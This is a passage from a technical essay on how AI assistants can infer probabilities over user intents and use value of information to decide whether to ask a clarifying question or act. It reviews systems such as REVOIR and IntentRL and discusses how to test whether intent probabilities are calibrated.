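| anything else | .05 | .04 | .025 |

Restructuring was 0.6 times as probable as deletion before the idea and 1.8 times as probable afterwards. Applying reverse Bayesianism to the posteriors would have kept the ratio at 0.6 and left the assistant too willing to delete code.

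*Unforeseen Evidence* suggests a defense of the rule. A person's beliefs after a discovery can reflect both the wider range of possibilities and ordinary updating on evidence, so a change in the ratios doesn't show that the rule failed. In the example, the priors for restructuring and deletion stay at .30 and .10, and only the likelihood changes. Steele and Stefánsson could answer that there is no new evidence, because the user's remark is the same as before and the assistant has only thought of another explanation for it.

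For a designer, the disagreement matters less than what the assistant stores. When a new idea changes what an old message meant, the assistant can't correct its posteriors from their current values alone. It needs the priors and the conversation so that it can score the messages again under every hypothesis the idea affects.

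## Using the probabilities to ask or to act

Once an assistant has a probability for each intent, it has to choose between making an edit and asking a question first. To compare these options it needs utilities, which are numbers for how good each action would be under each intent. The expected utility of an action a is

EU(a) = Σ b(θ) · U(θ, a), summed over the intents θ,

where b(θ) is the probability of intent θ and U(θ, a) is the utility of a if the user wants θ. An assistant that has to act at once should take the action with the highest expected utility. Call that highest value V(b).

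Suppose the assistant with the untidy script has two tools, a formatter that follows the team's style guide where it applies and a program that deletes unused functions. An edit the user wants is worth 1, unwanted formatting is worth 0, and deleting code the user wanted to keep is worth -20.

| The user wants... | Probability | Run the formatter | Delete unused functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| the formatting cleaned up | .55 | 1 | −20 |
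| unused functions deleted | .10 | 0 | 1 |
| restructuring or anything else | .35 | 0 | −20 |
| *Expected utility* | | .55 | −17.9 |

If it can't ask, the assistant should clearly run the formatter.

The value of information of a question is the average amount by which the answer improves on V(b). Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, write it as

VoI(q) = Σ p(y) · V(b_y) − V(b), summed over the possible answers y,

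where b_y is the assistant's set of probabilities after answer y. The assistant should ask if this is greater than the cost of the question to the user. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces the idea back to work by Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966.

If the assistant asks "Should I delete the unused functions?" and users answer correctly, 10% say yes and get the deletion they wanted. The rest say no and get the formatter, which satisfies another 55% of all users. Expected utility rises from .55 to .65, so the question is worth .10.

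With these two tools, no question can be worth more than .10, because even an assistant that knew every user's intent could satisfy only 65% of users. This ceiling is the expected value of perfect information. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) uses this value to model how people choose between answering and asking. In its experiments, people responded both to their uncertainty and to the downsides of the possible actions.

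### Information gain depends on the list

Many systems choose questions by expected information gain instead, which is the average fall in entropy:

IG(q) = H(b) − Σ p(y) · H(b_y).

*Interactive Text-to-SQL via Expected Information Gain for Disambiguation* (2025) uses expected information gain to decide which ambiguity in a database request to clear up first. The formula doesn't include utilities, so it is easier to apply, but the result depends on how the assistant lists its hypotheses.

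Suppose the assistant lists S1 ("the user wants the formatting cleaned up") and S2 ("the user wants the layout tidied") as rivals and splits the .55 probability equally between them. The entropy of the list rises from 1.54 bits to 2.09. The extra .55 bits come from one bit of uncertainty about which wording to use, weighted by the .55 probability that the user wants formatting.

The assistant could now ask "Would you call this formatting or layout?" If S1 users say "formatting", S2 users say "layout" and everybody else picks a word at random, the information gain is .55 bits. The question about deleting functions gains only .47 bits, so an assistant that maximises information gain would ask about the word.

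That question has zero value, because the formatter is the best tool whichever word the user picks. Splitting an intent into two parts with the same utilities never changes an expected utility, since .275 × 1 + .275 × 1 = .55 × 1. It does increase entropy, because −p log p for the whole is less than the sum of that term over the two parts.

Calculating the value of information still requires the right total probability on each set of intents that the same action serves. The stricter action test described earlier, which compares every available action, is the safe way to form these sets. Sharing .55 among any number of paraphrases keeps the total right, but dividing the probabilities of the five original sentences by 1.80 gives the three formatting sentences a total of .75 instead of .55.

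If the assistant also has a third tool, for restructuring, it can ask the user to choose among the three. With the right probabilities, asking raises expected utility from .55 to .95, a gain of .40. With the badly divided list, asking seems to raise it from .75 to 1, a gain of only .25. This smaller gain makes the assistant look more certain than it should, although the list's entropy of 2.13 bits makes it look less certain.

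Grouping the hypotheses by meaning before calculating the entropy removes the paraphrases. *CLAIM* (2026) does something similar by clustering a model's answers before and after a simulated clarification. But a question can still provide information that doesn't affect the decision. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent choosing between two flights on the same airline that arrive at different times. Asking about the traveller's favourite airline reveals something about them, but only asking when they need to arrive helps to choose a flight.

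Nguyen-Hien and colleagues show that information gain is a special case of value of information, in which the reward is the logarithmic score, the logarithm of the probability given to the true intent. Maximising information gain is therefore the right policy for a forecaster whose only task is to name the true hypothesis, but not necessarily for an assistant that also has to edit the script.

### When deletion is worth a question

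In the two-tool example, the value of asking about deletion equals the probability of S5 ("the user wants unused functions deleted"), as long as the formatter is the best tool to use without asking. If a question inconveniences the user by .08, the assistant should ask when that probability is above .08.

When the assistant uses the correct probability of .10 that the user wants the deletion, it asks, with an expected gain of .02. Dividing by 1.80 lowers that probability to .056, so the assistant runs the formatter without asking, and the 10% of users who wanted the deletion don't get it.

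That mistake lowers utility by only .02 per request on average. Errors near the top of the scale lower it much more. For an assistant that leans towards deletion, asking first avoids a loss of 20 whenever the user wants to keep the functions, so asking is better until the probability of S5 reaches about .996. If an overconfident assistant puts it at .997 when the right figure is .95, it deletes without asking, and its actual expected utility is at least .92 lower than if it had asked. With utilities like these, a designer should worry more about a model that assigns .997 too often than about one that fails to distinguish .10 from .056.

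A single confidence threshold works badly because the two limits differ. An assistant that acts whenever its confidence exceeds .90 would ask too often before running the formatter and far too rarely before running the deletion program.

Dong and colleagues tested the value-of-information rule with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on guessing games, flight recommendations and online shopping. In one game the agent earned a reward of 1 for identifying an animal, and in another it earned 10 for diagnosing a disease. The rule matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. This is good evidence for the rule, because the alternatives included confidence thresholds tuned for each task and each penalty for asking a question.

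However, the calculation needs the probabilities that would follow each possible answer, and Dong and colleagues get these by showing the model an imagined answer and asking for a new distribution. The law of total probability requires these distributions, weighted by how likely each answer is, to average to the original one, but nothing ensures that they do. In theory, a free question never has negative expected value for an agent that updates correctly and then picks the best action, but this isn't guaranteed for a model whose probabilities are incoherent.

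Huang and colleagues point out that even a good answer can do harm if the agent misuses it. They ran several methods on ten tests with Qwen3-4B, a small model. On one test, a rule based on estimated value of information scored 39.0%, while the same model with a plain prompt scored 49.1%. Their own method continues a training conversation from the same point with and without a question, and uses the difference in outcome to learn what the question is worth to that agent. It had the highest average score across the ten tests.

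A question is also useless if the user can't answer it. For example, a user may know whether they want dead code removed but not which functions are dead. *Asking What Matters* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to ask for information that affects whether a coding task succeeds and that users can realistically supply. The model matched GPT-5 while asking 41% fewer questions.

Utilities are the hardest part to supply for a request like "tidy up this script". *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) avoids this difficulty in its benchmark by turning each task into an optimisation problem, so a program can calculate exactly how much each missing fact could change the best decision. The −20 for deleting wanted code does not come from such a calculation, so a designer would have to choose it.

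### Where information gain works well

Grand, Pepe and colleagues (2026), in *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?*, studied a version of the game Battleship in which a player can either fire at a square or ask a yes-or-no question about where the ships are. Their program keeps a weighted set of possible boards, as in the particle methods described earlier. It uses three rules:

1. Among several questions written by a language model, it picks the one with the highest information gain.
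2. It fires at the square most likely to contain a ship.
3. It asks the question if .95 times the expected chance of a hit after the answer is higher than the chance of a hit now.

The last rule is a simple form of value of information, with hits as the utility.

Each agent played 54 games, with up to 15 questions and 40 shots in each. The score balanced ships hit against shots wasted, on a scale from 0 to 1. Choosing better questions alone raised the scores of Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4o by less than .03. With all three rules, Llama 4 Scout rose from .367 to .764 and GPT-4o from .450 to .782, compared with .716 for GPT-5 without them. The weaker models had been getting information they couldn't turn into good shots.

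In the game Guess Who?, where a player tries to identify a hidden character, the first two rules raised GPT-4o's success rate from 61.7% to 90.0%. Information gain suits these games because no two entries on the list mean the same thing, and a player with many questions left can expect almost any narrowing of the possibilities to help later.

A one-step calculation of value can miss that later use. Grand and colleagues allow for wrong answers, and give the information gain of a yes-or-no question as

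IG = H₂(ε + (1 − 2ε) · p) − H₂(ε),

where p is the probability that the true answer is yes, ε is the chance that the reply is wrong, and H₂ is the entropy of a two-way choice. If 10% of replies are wrong, the question about deletion still gains .21 bits. But a "yes" raises the probability of S5 only from .10 to .50, which is far too low to risk losing 20. The assistant would run the formatter after either answer, so the question is worth nothing by itself.

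With these utilities, a single question has value only if fewer than about 0.5% of replies are wrong. Three "yes" replies in a row would raise the probability to .99 if the errors were independent. An assistant that looks only one question ahead would never ask the first question, though one that maximises information gain would. In practice, it would be better to show the user exactly which functions would be removed and ask for confirmation, which should make wrong replies rarer.

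### REVOIR

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' system, REVOIR, applies value of information to intents written as sentences. In their question-answering experiment, it does the following each time the user sends a message:

1. A language model proposes five possible intents. Its instructions are to merge any two that the same answer would satisfy.
2. The model scores each intent from 0 to 10 for how consistent it is with the conversation. Dividing by the total turns the scores into weights.
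3. The model writes an answer to the request and rates how well it would serve each intent. The weighted average of these ratings is the value of acting now.
4. The model writes five possible clarifying questions. For each question and each intent, it imagines the user's reply, updates the weights, writes a new answer and rates that.
5. REVOIR subtracts a cost for long messages and compares the best question with acting now. It asks only if asking has the higher value.

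When the user can correct a bad answer, step 3 also counts the value of a second attempt. REVOIR estimates the chance of a correction as one minus the largest weight. This accounts for the fact that acting, like asking, can show what the user wants, which a question-only calculation leaves out. Acting for this purpose makes sense only if mistakes are easy to undo.

The merging in step 1 handles most paraphrases. The weights in step 2 are less satisfactory as probabilities, because they measure how consistent an intent is with the conversation rather than how often users have that intent. The scale gives 10 to an intent that fits perfectly and 5 to one that the conversation neither supports nor contradicts. If formatting scored 10 and deletion 5, formatting would get only twice the weight of deletion, but the right ratio in the example is 5.5 to 1. An assistant using these weights would ask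 about deletion too often.

### What the tests of REVOIR found

CondAmbigQA is a set of ambiguous questions, each with several possible meanings and an answer for each meaning. The same language model, GPT-4o-mini, played the user, with one of the meanings in mind, and scored the final answer from 0 to 1. (Whether simulated users behave like real ones is a matter for the next section.) These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B, with the same limits on message length for REVOIR and the version of it that uses information gain:

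| Method | Questions, if the first answer is final | Score | Questions + corrections, if the user can correct | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVOIR | 1.94 | .537 | 1.00 + 1.25 | .564 |
| Information gain | 1.96 | .526 | 2.24 + 1.39 | .560 |
| Entropy threshold | 3.86 | .522 | 9.91 + 1.95 | .541 |
| ReAct | 3.80 | .541 | 4.45 + .64 | .568 |
| Answering directly | 0 | .495 | | |

With the entropy threshold, the system keeps asking questions until the weights are concentrated enough. ReAct has no list of intents, and the model just writes a sentence of reasoning before it asks or answers.

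ReAct scores slightly higher than REVOIR here, so REVOIR's main advantage is that it asks fewer questions. It was also the only method in the table that asked fewer questions when users could correct it. With looser limits on length, the information-gain version asked up to nine questions but never scored above .540 when the first answer was final, while REVOIR scored .553 with 5.6 questions. This supports the argument that falling entropy is a poor guide to when to stop asking.

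With the larger Llama 3.1 70B and with GPT-5.4-mini, REVOIR scored higher than ReAct when the first answer was final. The information-gain and entropy methods came close to REVOIR, but with GPT-5.4-mini they asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. Giving GPT-5.4-mini more time to reason under ReAct didn't make it ask more questions, and above the "low" setting it asked very few.

In ADAPT, a test of household help, an agent cooks in a text-based simulation for someone with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first. Its score is the share of those preferences it satisfies. All the methods below used Llama 3.1 70B.

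| Method | Satisfied, familiar people | Satisfied, new people | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never asking | 27.5% | 28.6% | 0 |
| Always asking | 52.1% | 50.8% | about 22 |
| Fine-tuned policy (Reflection-DPO) | 44.1% | 42.9% | 9.5 to 9.8 |
| REVOIR, no example profiles | 51.5% | 49.5% | 2.0 to 2.2 |
| REVOIR, with example profiles | 58.8% | 56.0% | 2.0 to 2.1 |

REVOIR satisfied 13 to 15 percentage points more preferences than the fine-tuned policy and asked about a fifth as many questions. It did so even though it had to ask all its questions before it started cooking, while the other agents could ask while cooking.

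It is harder to say how much of this comes from value of information. The example profiles are full lists of other people's preferences, and for "familiar people" they also include the served person's own profile, so the 56.0% for new people is the fairer figure. The way REVOIR stored its beliefs also mattered a lot. The versions in the table keep a separate yes-or-no probability for each preference. Without example profiles, versions that weighted complete sets of preferences satisfied only 33% to 36%, about the same as ReAct. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues didn't run the information-gain or entropy methods on ADAPT, so the only direct comparison with value of information is on CondAmbigQA.

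Assigning separate probabilities works, which is useful when an assistant's user might want both clean formatting and the dead code removed. The assistant can treat each wish as its own question instead of listing every combination.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues acknowledge that REVOIR looks only one question ahead, so it could miss the value of a series of confirmations like the one about deletion. It also can't freely mix questions with partial actions, and they haven't tested it with real users.

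### Answering several readings at once

An assistant can sometimes avoid choosing between asking and acting by answering several interpretations at once. This happened by accident in the CondAmbigQA tests, where Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scored higher when it answered directly with some reasoning than every method that asked questions. When asked who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, it listed the actors from several versions. The scoring didn't penalise extra length, so covering many interpretations was a good strategy.

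Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, use a method called IntentRL to train a model to give up to five interpretations of a request in one response, each with its own answer. For "Show horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget", the model should give one database query that applies the budget to both genres and one that applies it only to thrillers. Training rewards the model for covering all the valid answers when a request is ambiguous, and for avoiding extra answers when it isn't. This requires examples of valid answers, but not written interpretations.

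On ambiguous database requests, a 4-billion-parameter model trained this way covered every valid reading 74.1% of the time. GPT-5.4 did so at most 16.0% of the time when prompted to list interpretations. Ten separate samples from the untrained small model, given an ordinary prompt, never covered all the readings of a request. This is another reason not to treat agreement among sampled answers as evidence that the request is clear.

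Saparina and Lapata also compared IntentRL with a pipeline in which the same trained model asks a clarifying question, a larger model lists the replies a user might give, and the trained model answers each one. IntentRL, which lists the interpretations directly, covered all valid answers for 61.0% of ambiguous questions about a passage, compared with 55.3% for the pipeline, and for 74.1% of database requests, compared with 63.4%. Poor clarifying questions and missing replies caused many of the pipeline's errors.

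This is weaker evidence against asking than it looks, because nobody had trained the model to write clarifying questions, and the comparison measured coverage but not the effort of reading several answers or replying to a question. IntentRL also added interpretations that nobody intended, which is largely why only 40.7% of its answers to clear questions about a passage were right. Saparina and Lapata haven't studied which format users prefer, and they suggest that questions may be better when a request has more than five plausible interpretations. They favour a hybrid in which the user picks from a list of interpretations or writes their own.

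For the script, the assistant with three tools could prepare three drafts, one formatted, one restructured and one without the unused functions, and let the user choose. This would satisfy the same 95% of users as asking them which tool to use. If a question takes .08 of the user's effort, the drafts are better only when reading each one takes less than about .027. That is plausible for short answers to a factual question but not for three versions of a long program.

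If the user is away and can't answer questions, the assistant should list any draft whose probability is higher than the penalty for making the user read it. With a penalty of .08, the draft that deletes the unused functions belongs on the list if S5 has a probability of .10, but not if the assistant thinks the probability is .056. IntentRL can't make this choice because it doesn't assign probabilities to its interpretations.

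## Testing whether intent probabilities are calibrated

A tester can't tell from a single request whether 70% was the right probability for S1, "the user wants the formatting cleaned up". The tester has to collect many requests for which the assistant gave a hypothesis about 70% and count how often the hypothesis was true. If the assistant is perfectly calibrated, the hypothesis would be true for 61 to 79 out of 100 such requests about 95% of the time. Narrowing that range to between 68% and 72% takes about 2,000 requests.

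The tester also needs to know whether S1 was true each time. Unlike the answer to a trivia question, what somebody wanted can't be looked up in an encyclopedia, so the tester needs other evidence.

| Source of truth | What it records | Main error |
|---|---|---|
| Written intent given to a simulated user | The intent the tester chose | Real users may have other intents and be less clear about them |
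| User's later statement | What the user says they wanted | Some users change their minds, and many never reply |
| Acceptance of the result | Whether the user kept the edit | Users accept edits they didn't want |
| Annotator's judgment | How another person reads the request | The annotator may have to guess too |

The right answer is least in doubt when the tester writes the user's intent. In REVOIR's tests, the simulated user's instructions said that it knew exactly what it had meant and should answer in one sentence, using only its background. Real users are less reliable. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested part of this difference by having the simulated user give replies such as "I don't remember exactly" 20% of the time. REVOIR still gave the most accurate answers when its first answer was final. But the tester also decides how common each intent is. If the tester writes one formatting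 intent and one deletion intent for the same request, deletion is right in half of the tests, regardless of how often real users want it.

A user's later statement has more authority, although it may describe a preference that formed only when the assistant asked. A tester should also record what the user wanted when the assistant gave its probability, because this can change. In the assistance games of Ma and colleagues, for example, a goal leaves the user's list once the assistant has satisfied it. A bigger problem is that the users who reply may not be representative. Suppose 55% of users want formatting and the assistant runs the formatter for everybody. If half of the satisfied users and 90% of the others comment afterwards, only about 40% of the comments come from users who wanted formatting.

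Acceptance can be misleading even when people pay attention. In the earlier example, 36% of users would accept an edit that deletes unused functions, though only 10% want one. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues checked their simulated user against human annotators, who read a question's intended meaning and a finished conversation, then said whether the last answer would have satisfied them. In six conversations, the annotators accepted an answer that conflicted with the intended meaning. The conflict was hard to notice because they hadn't seen the correct answer.

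Annotators also disagree with each other. In that study, eight annotators judged the same ten conversations. They were unanimous on only six and split 4–4 on one, even though they could see the intended meaning. Someone who reads only "tidy up this script" has much less to go on. If 70% of such readers choose formatting, that shows how people understand the request, but the share of writers who want formatting may differ.

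For an assistant that already has users, the best way to find out what they intend is probably to ask a random sample of them a fixed question before they see any edit. The question should list the intent cells, including "no particular style" and "something else".

### Scoring sentences that overlap

If the user wants the team's style guide followed, S1, S2 and S3 are all true. A scoring program that accepts only one right answer would have to pick one of them, and S3 is the natural choice because it is the most specific. The table compares the Brier penalties.

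| The user wants... | Probability | True? | Penalty | Penalty if only S3 counts as true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the formatting cleaned up (S1) | .55 | yes | .2025 | .3025 |
| the layout tidied (S2) | .55 | yes | .2025 | .3025 |
| it formatted to the team's style guide (S3) | .25 | yes | .5625 | .5625 |
| the code made simpler (S4) | .35 | no | .1225 | .1225 |
| unused functions deleted (S5) | .10 | no | .0100 | .0100 |
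| *Total* | | | 1.10 | 1.30 |

The one-winner rule distorts scores most when the assistant knows exactly what the user wants. An assistant that gives 100% to S1, S2 and S3 and zero to the others is completely right, but it gets a penalty of 2. One that gives 100% to S3 and zero to S1 gets no penalty, even though its probabilities are incoherent. If S1 counts as true only when the user has no particular style in mind, the best probability to report for it falls from .55 to .30.

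The tester should instead score either the intent cells or each sentence as its own yes-or-no question. With cells, the penalty for this user is

(1 − .25)² + .30² + .30² + .10² + .05² = .755.

Scoring separate questions gives the total of 1.10 in the table. The two totals come from different sets of questions, so they aren't comparable. Scoring cells is better when the assistant may write any number of paraphrases, because the paraphrases can't affect the result. Separate questions are suitable when users can want several things at once.

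With separate questions, S1 and S2 are always both true or both false. A hundred requests therefore produce 200 results for these two sentences, but only 100 are independent, so the tester should base the margin of error on the number of requests. For S4, the tester has to decide beforehand which edits count as making code simpler.

### Calibrated and useless

"The user wants something" is true of everybody who makes a request. An assistant that gives it 100% is perfectly calibrated and gets a Brier penalty of zero, but has learned nothing about what to do. Such sentences can also hide poor forecasts. The five sentences in the table have an average penalty of .22, and adding five obvious truths, each given 100%, would halve it to .11. The tester should therefore choose the sentences, or at least score every assistant on the same ones.

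Calibrated forecasts are useful only if they are also sharp, meaning that they concentrate probability on a few possibilities. Sharpness has to be measured over the five intent cells, because a forecast of 100% for "the user wants something" looks as sharp as possible but is compatible with any division of probability among those cells.

Two calibrated assistants can differ in sharpness on S1, and a test that reported only calibration would rate them equally. Suppose one assigns S1 a probability of .55 for every user. The other looks at the project's files first, then assigns .90 for half of the users and .20 for the other half. Because both are calibrated, the expected Brier penalty for a reported probability r is r(1 − r). The average penalty is .55 × .45 = .2475 for the first assistant and (.09 + .16) / 2 = .125 for the second.

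### When the judge makes mistakes

All these calculations assume that the tester knows which sentences are true. Suppose instead that a judge, human or automatic, wrongly accepts 10% of false claims and wrongly rejects 10% of true ones. Of the claims that are true 80% of the time, the judge accepts

.90 × .80 + .10 × .20 = .74.

A perfectly calibrated assistant would look overconfident by 6 points. In general, if a is the rate of false acceptances and b the rate of false rejections,

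apparent share = (1 − b) × true share + a × (1 − true share),

and solving for the true share gives the correction:

true share = (apparent share − a) / (1 − a − b).

Here that is (.74 − .10) / .80 = .80.

The check of REVOIR's simulated user shows how large such errors can be. The simulated user agreed with people on 72 of 89 conversations (81%), but it accepted 7 of the 15 answers that people rejected (47%) and rejected 10 of the 74 that people accepted (14%). The last column shows what a judge with those error rates would report about intents.

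| True share | Apparent share with 10% errors of each kind | Apparent share with the error rates from the REVOIR check |
|---|---|---|
| .95 | .86 | .84 |
| .80 | .74 | .79 |
| .55 | .54 | .69 |
| .10 | .18 | .51 |

The last row is the worrying one for S5, because with the second judge, an intent that 10% of users have would seem right half the time. A designer who fitted a correction to those verdicts would teach the assistant to expect deletion far too often. Proper scoring rules don't prevent this, because the number that scores best is then the probability that the judge will say yes.

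Reversing the error works only if the two error rates add up to less than 1 and the tester has measured them on cases like the ones in the test. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues had only 15 answers that people rejected, so a 95% interval for the 47% runs from about 25% to 70%. They also chose conversations partly by the simulator's verdict, which can distort both rates.

The reference judgments also have to be right. Six of the simulator's ten "false" rejections were the cases where people accepted an answer that conflicted with the intended meaning. Counting those six rejections as correct lowers the false acceptance rate to 33% and the false rejection rate to 6%.

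The error rates must also be the same at every level of confidence. Suppose the judge is a language model that tends to misread requests as the assistant does, so that it wrongly accepts 30% of false claims when the assistant is 80% confident. The apparent share is .78, and a correction that assumes a false acceptance rate of 10% raises it to .85, so the assistant would look underconfident even though it was calibrated.

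Even a valid correction magnifies random error. When the correction divides by .80, the tester needs about 1.6 times as many requests for the same precision. With the error rates from the REVOIR check, the divisor is .40, and the tester needs about six times as many.

### What the datasets can test

In AmbigQA, a task introduced in 2020, a system must find every plausible answer to a question and, for each one, rewrite the question so that it has only that answer. Its dataset, AmbigNQ, has 14,042 questions. Each rewritten question is a possible intent, so the dataset could be used to test intent probabilities, but only if its lists of intents are accurate. If a list omits a reading, an assistant that gives that reading some probability will look wrong, and if a list contains a duplicate, one intent is counted as two. *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) uses both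 the original data and its own curated version, which it describes as high-quality.

People can also disagree about whether a question is ambiguous at all. *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (2026) rechecked 2,000 AmbigNQ questions and changed 206 labels from ambiguous to unambiguous and 15 the other way. Most of these changes probably reflect a different definition, under which a question is ambiguous only if its answers logically conflict. The paper also fixed clearer errors, correcting 73 wrong or outdated answers and adding 56 missing ones.

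Li, Li and colleagues (2025) designed *CondAmbigQA*, the set used to test REVOIR, to make the lists more consistent. They retrieved 20 Wikipedia passages for each question, GPT-4o drafted the possible answers with the conditions under which each is correct, and people checked and corrected the drafts. For "Who was the king of England in 1688?", the answer is James II before the Glorious Revolution and William III after it. The process took 5 to 7 minutes per question, compared with up to 15 to 20 by hand. The lists can still omit a meaning that the passages don't mention, and a model related to GPT-4o may guess the drafted meanings more easily than the ones real users have in mind.

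The most serious gap for calibration is that the conditions have no weights. The version used in the REVOIR tests has 200 questions, which form 380 pairs with their intended meanings. Testing each pair once makes every listed meaning of a question equally common in the test.

Suppose the list for "Who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*?" has two entries, the 1947 film and the 1994 remake, and 80% of the people who ask mean the older film. An assistant that correctly gives the 1947 film .80 gets an expected Brier penalty of .34 on the dataset, while one that gives it .50 gets .25. With real users the penalties would be .16 and .25, so the worse forecaster scores better on the dataset. Tang and colleagues mention earlier work by Tim Tomov and colleagues that records how likely each answer is, which is closer to what a calibration test needs.

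Tang and colleagues also distinguish the meanings a question has from those a particular model knows. "Who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*?" has one answer for the 1967 film and another for the 2016 film. A model that knows only the 2016 film may always answer "Scarlett Johansson", regardless of how many users mean that film.

CircleClar estimates which answers a model can reach. The model lists plausible answers to a question, writes a clarified question for each, and answers each clarified question several times. The method keeps an answer if the model reliably gives it again when asked the clarified question. CircleClar scored best in 7 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, on a measure that counts both missing and extra answers. It doesn't assign probabilities to the answers it lists, but a tester could use the list to tell whether an assistant gave an intent too little weight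 or didn't know of it.

ADAPT, the cooking test, is better suited to scoring. Each simulated person has a written list of preferences, and the best version of REVOIR keeps a separate yes-or-no probability for each preference. A tester could compare those probabilities with the lists. The result would show calibration for the simulated people, and the designers chose how common each of their preferences is. A preference missing from a list also isn't necessarily false, because the person may not care.

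### Task success is a different measurement

The main results for REVOIR and for Ma and colleagues' system, GOOD, measure how well the assistant served a simulated user. They can't show that the probabilities are calibrated. In the earlier example with two tools and no chance to ask, the assistant should run the formatter whether the probability of deletion is .10 or .60, so its success rate is the same in both cases.

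A score of .54 doesn't mean that the assistant identified the right intent 54% of the time. In REVOIR's question-answering test, a small model that saw the correct answer and only had to put it in its own words scored .62 out of 1, compared with .49 for answering directly. The automatic judge that gives these scores also has limits. People saw no difference in quality in 39 of 96 pairs of answers, and the judge agreed with their preference in 41 of the other 57.

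Ganesh and colleagues measured calibration when they compared intent classifiers, but each request had one of 60 fixed labels, so their comparison avoided the problems of overlapping and unlisted hypotheses.

### Rewording the request

A tester can check stability without knowing the user's intent. Kunievsky and Evans (2026), in *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*, divide the variation in a model's answers into three shares that add up to 1:

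- intent: how much the average answer changes when the request asks for something different
- wording: how much the average answer changes between wordings of the same request
- the rest: how much answers vary when the model gets the same text repeatedly.

The researchers used 24 estimation tasks on subjects such as travel and personal finance. Each task had 12 intents, which differed in details such as somebody's income. To get ten wordings of each task, they translated it through a chain of languages and back into English, then removed versions whose meaning had changed. Five models answered each version 25 times. Differences in intent explained about 20% of the variation in answers for the two smallest models and about 50% for the three larger ones. The larger models were also more sensitive to wording.

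The same calculation works for intent probabilities. Suppose an assistant assigns S1 probabilities of .80 and .70 for two wordings of one request, and .40 and .30 for two wordings of another. The averages are .75 and .35, and 94% of the variation comes from the difference between the requests, so the probabilities are very stable across wordings. But if S1 is true for 50% of users who make the first request and 10% of those who make the second, both averages are .25 too high. Kunievsky and Evans state that they measure consistency, not correctness.

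Their ideal is that wording has no effect once the intent is fixed. This makes sense for their tasks, where the text contains the full request, but an assistant inferring an unstated intent has to use the wording as evidence. If people who write "clean up this script" want functions deleted more often than people who write "tidy up this script", the two requests should get different probabilities. A tester can count a change in the probabilities as an error only when the rewording provides no new evidence about the user.

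### Conformal prediction with paraphrases

Conformal prediction can allow for rewording while keeping a guarantee. Xin, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, apply it to multiple-choice questions. Their method returns a set of options meant to include the right one at least 90% of the time. It works as follows:

1. A language model writes six paraphrases of the question.
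2. A small network reads the answering model's internal state for each paraphrase and gives a probability to every option. The network has learned from questions with known answers.
3. Each option y gets the score S(y) = average of [1 − P(y | paraphrase)] over the six paraphrases.
4. Separate calibration questions supply a cut-off that about 90% of right options fall below, with a small adjustment for sample size.
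5. For a new question, the set contains every option that scores at or below the cut-off.

As with Mohri and Hashimoto's method, the guarantee holds on average over questions, provided the new questions come from the same source as the calibration questions. It still holds if the same process rewords both sets of questions.

If only the new questions are reworded, the guarantee also requires that paraphrasing a reworded question produce the same wordings, with the same probabilities, as paraphrasing the original. A rewording that drops a detail would usually violate this condition, because later paraphrases can't restore the detail. If the two distributions of paraphrases differ by at most ε on average, coverage, the share of sets that contain the right option, changes by at most ε times the number of paraphrases. With six paraphrases and ε = .01, coverage could fall by up to 6 percentage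 points. Xin and colleagues don't show that their own paraphrasing meets the condition.

Results for Qwen3-8B on five general question sets were good when all the questions were reworded. Coverage was between 89.9% and 91.5%, and the answer sets contained 1.1 to 2.2 of the six options on average. Answer sets built with a standard score based on the model's raw probabilities averaged 1.8 to 5.7 options.

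The evidence is less consistent when only the test questions change. Coverage on MMLU is 92.1% in the main results, but it averages 85.5% over three runs in a separate analysis, clearly below the target. The averages for the other four sets are between 87.6% and 93.1%.

Most of the reduction in set size comes from the trained network. In a comparison that reworded only the test questions, the average set shrank from 2.89 options to 1.37 when the network learned from the original questions alone, and to 1.33 with the full method. Averaging over paraphrases mainly made the sets more stable, reducing the average number of options that entered or left a set after rewording from .20 to .17. Without the network, averaging raw probabilities over paraphrases raised that number from .36 to .58, so a designer can't assume averaging alone will help. The full method was 23 to 83 times slower than answering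 the question once.

To use this for intents, a designer would replace the options with intent cells, because several of S1 to S5 can be true together. Past requests with known intents would provide the calibration data. If an unreliable judge labeled those requests, the guarantee would cover the judge's labels instead of the users' intents.

Even a valid set doesn't show how likely its members are relative to each other, which an assistant needs to know. With the original probabilities for "tidy up this script", the smallest set that reaches 90% contains both formatting cells, restructuring, and deletion, but it doesn't show that restructuring is three times as likely as deletion.
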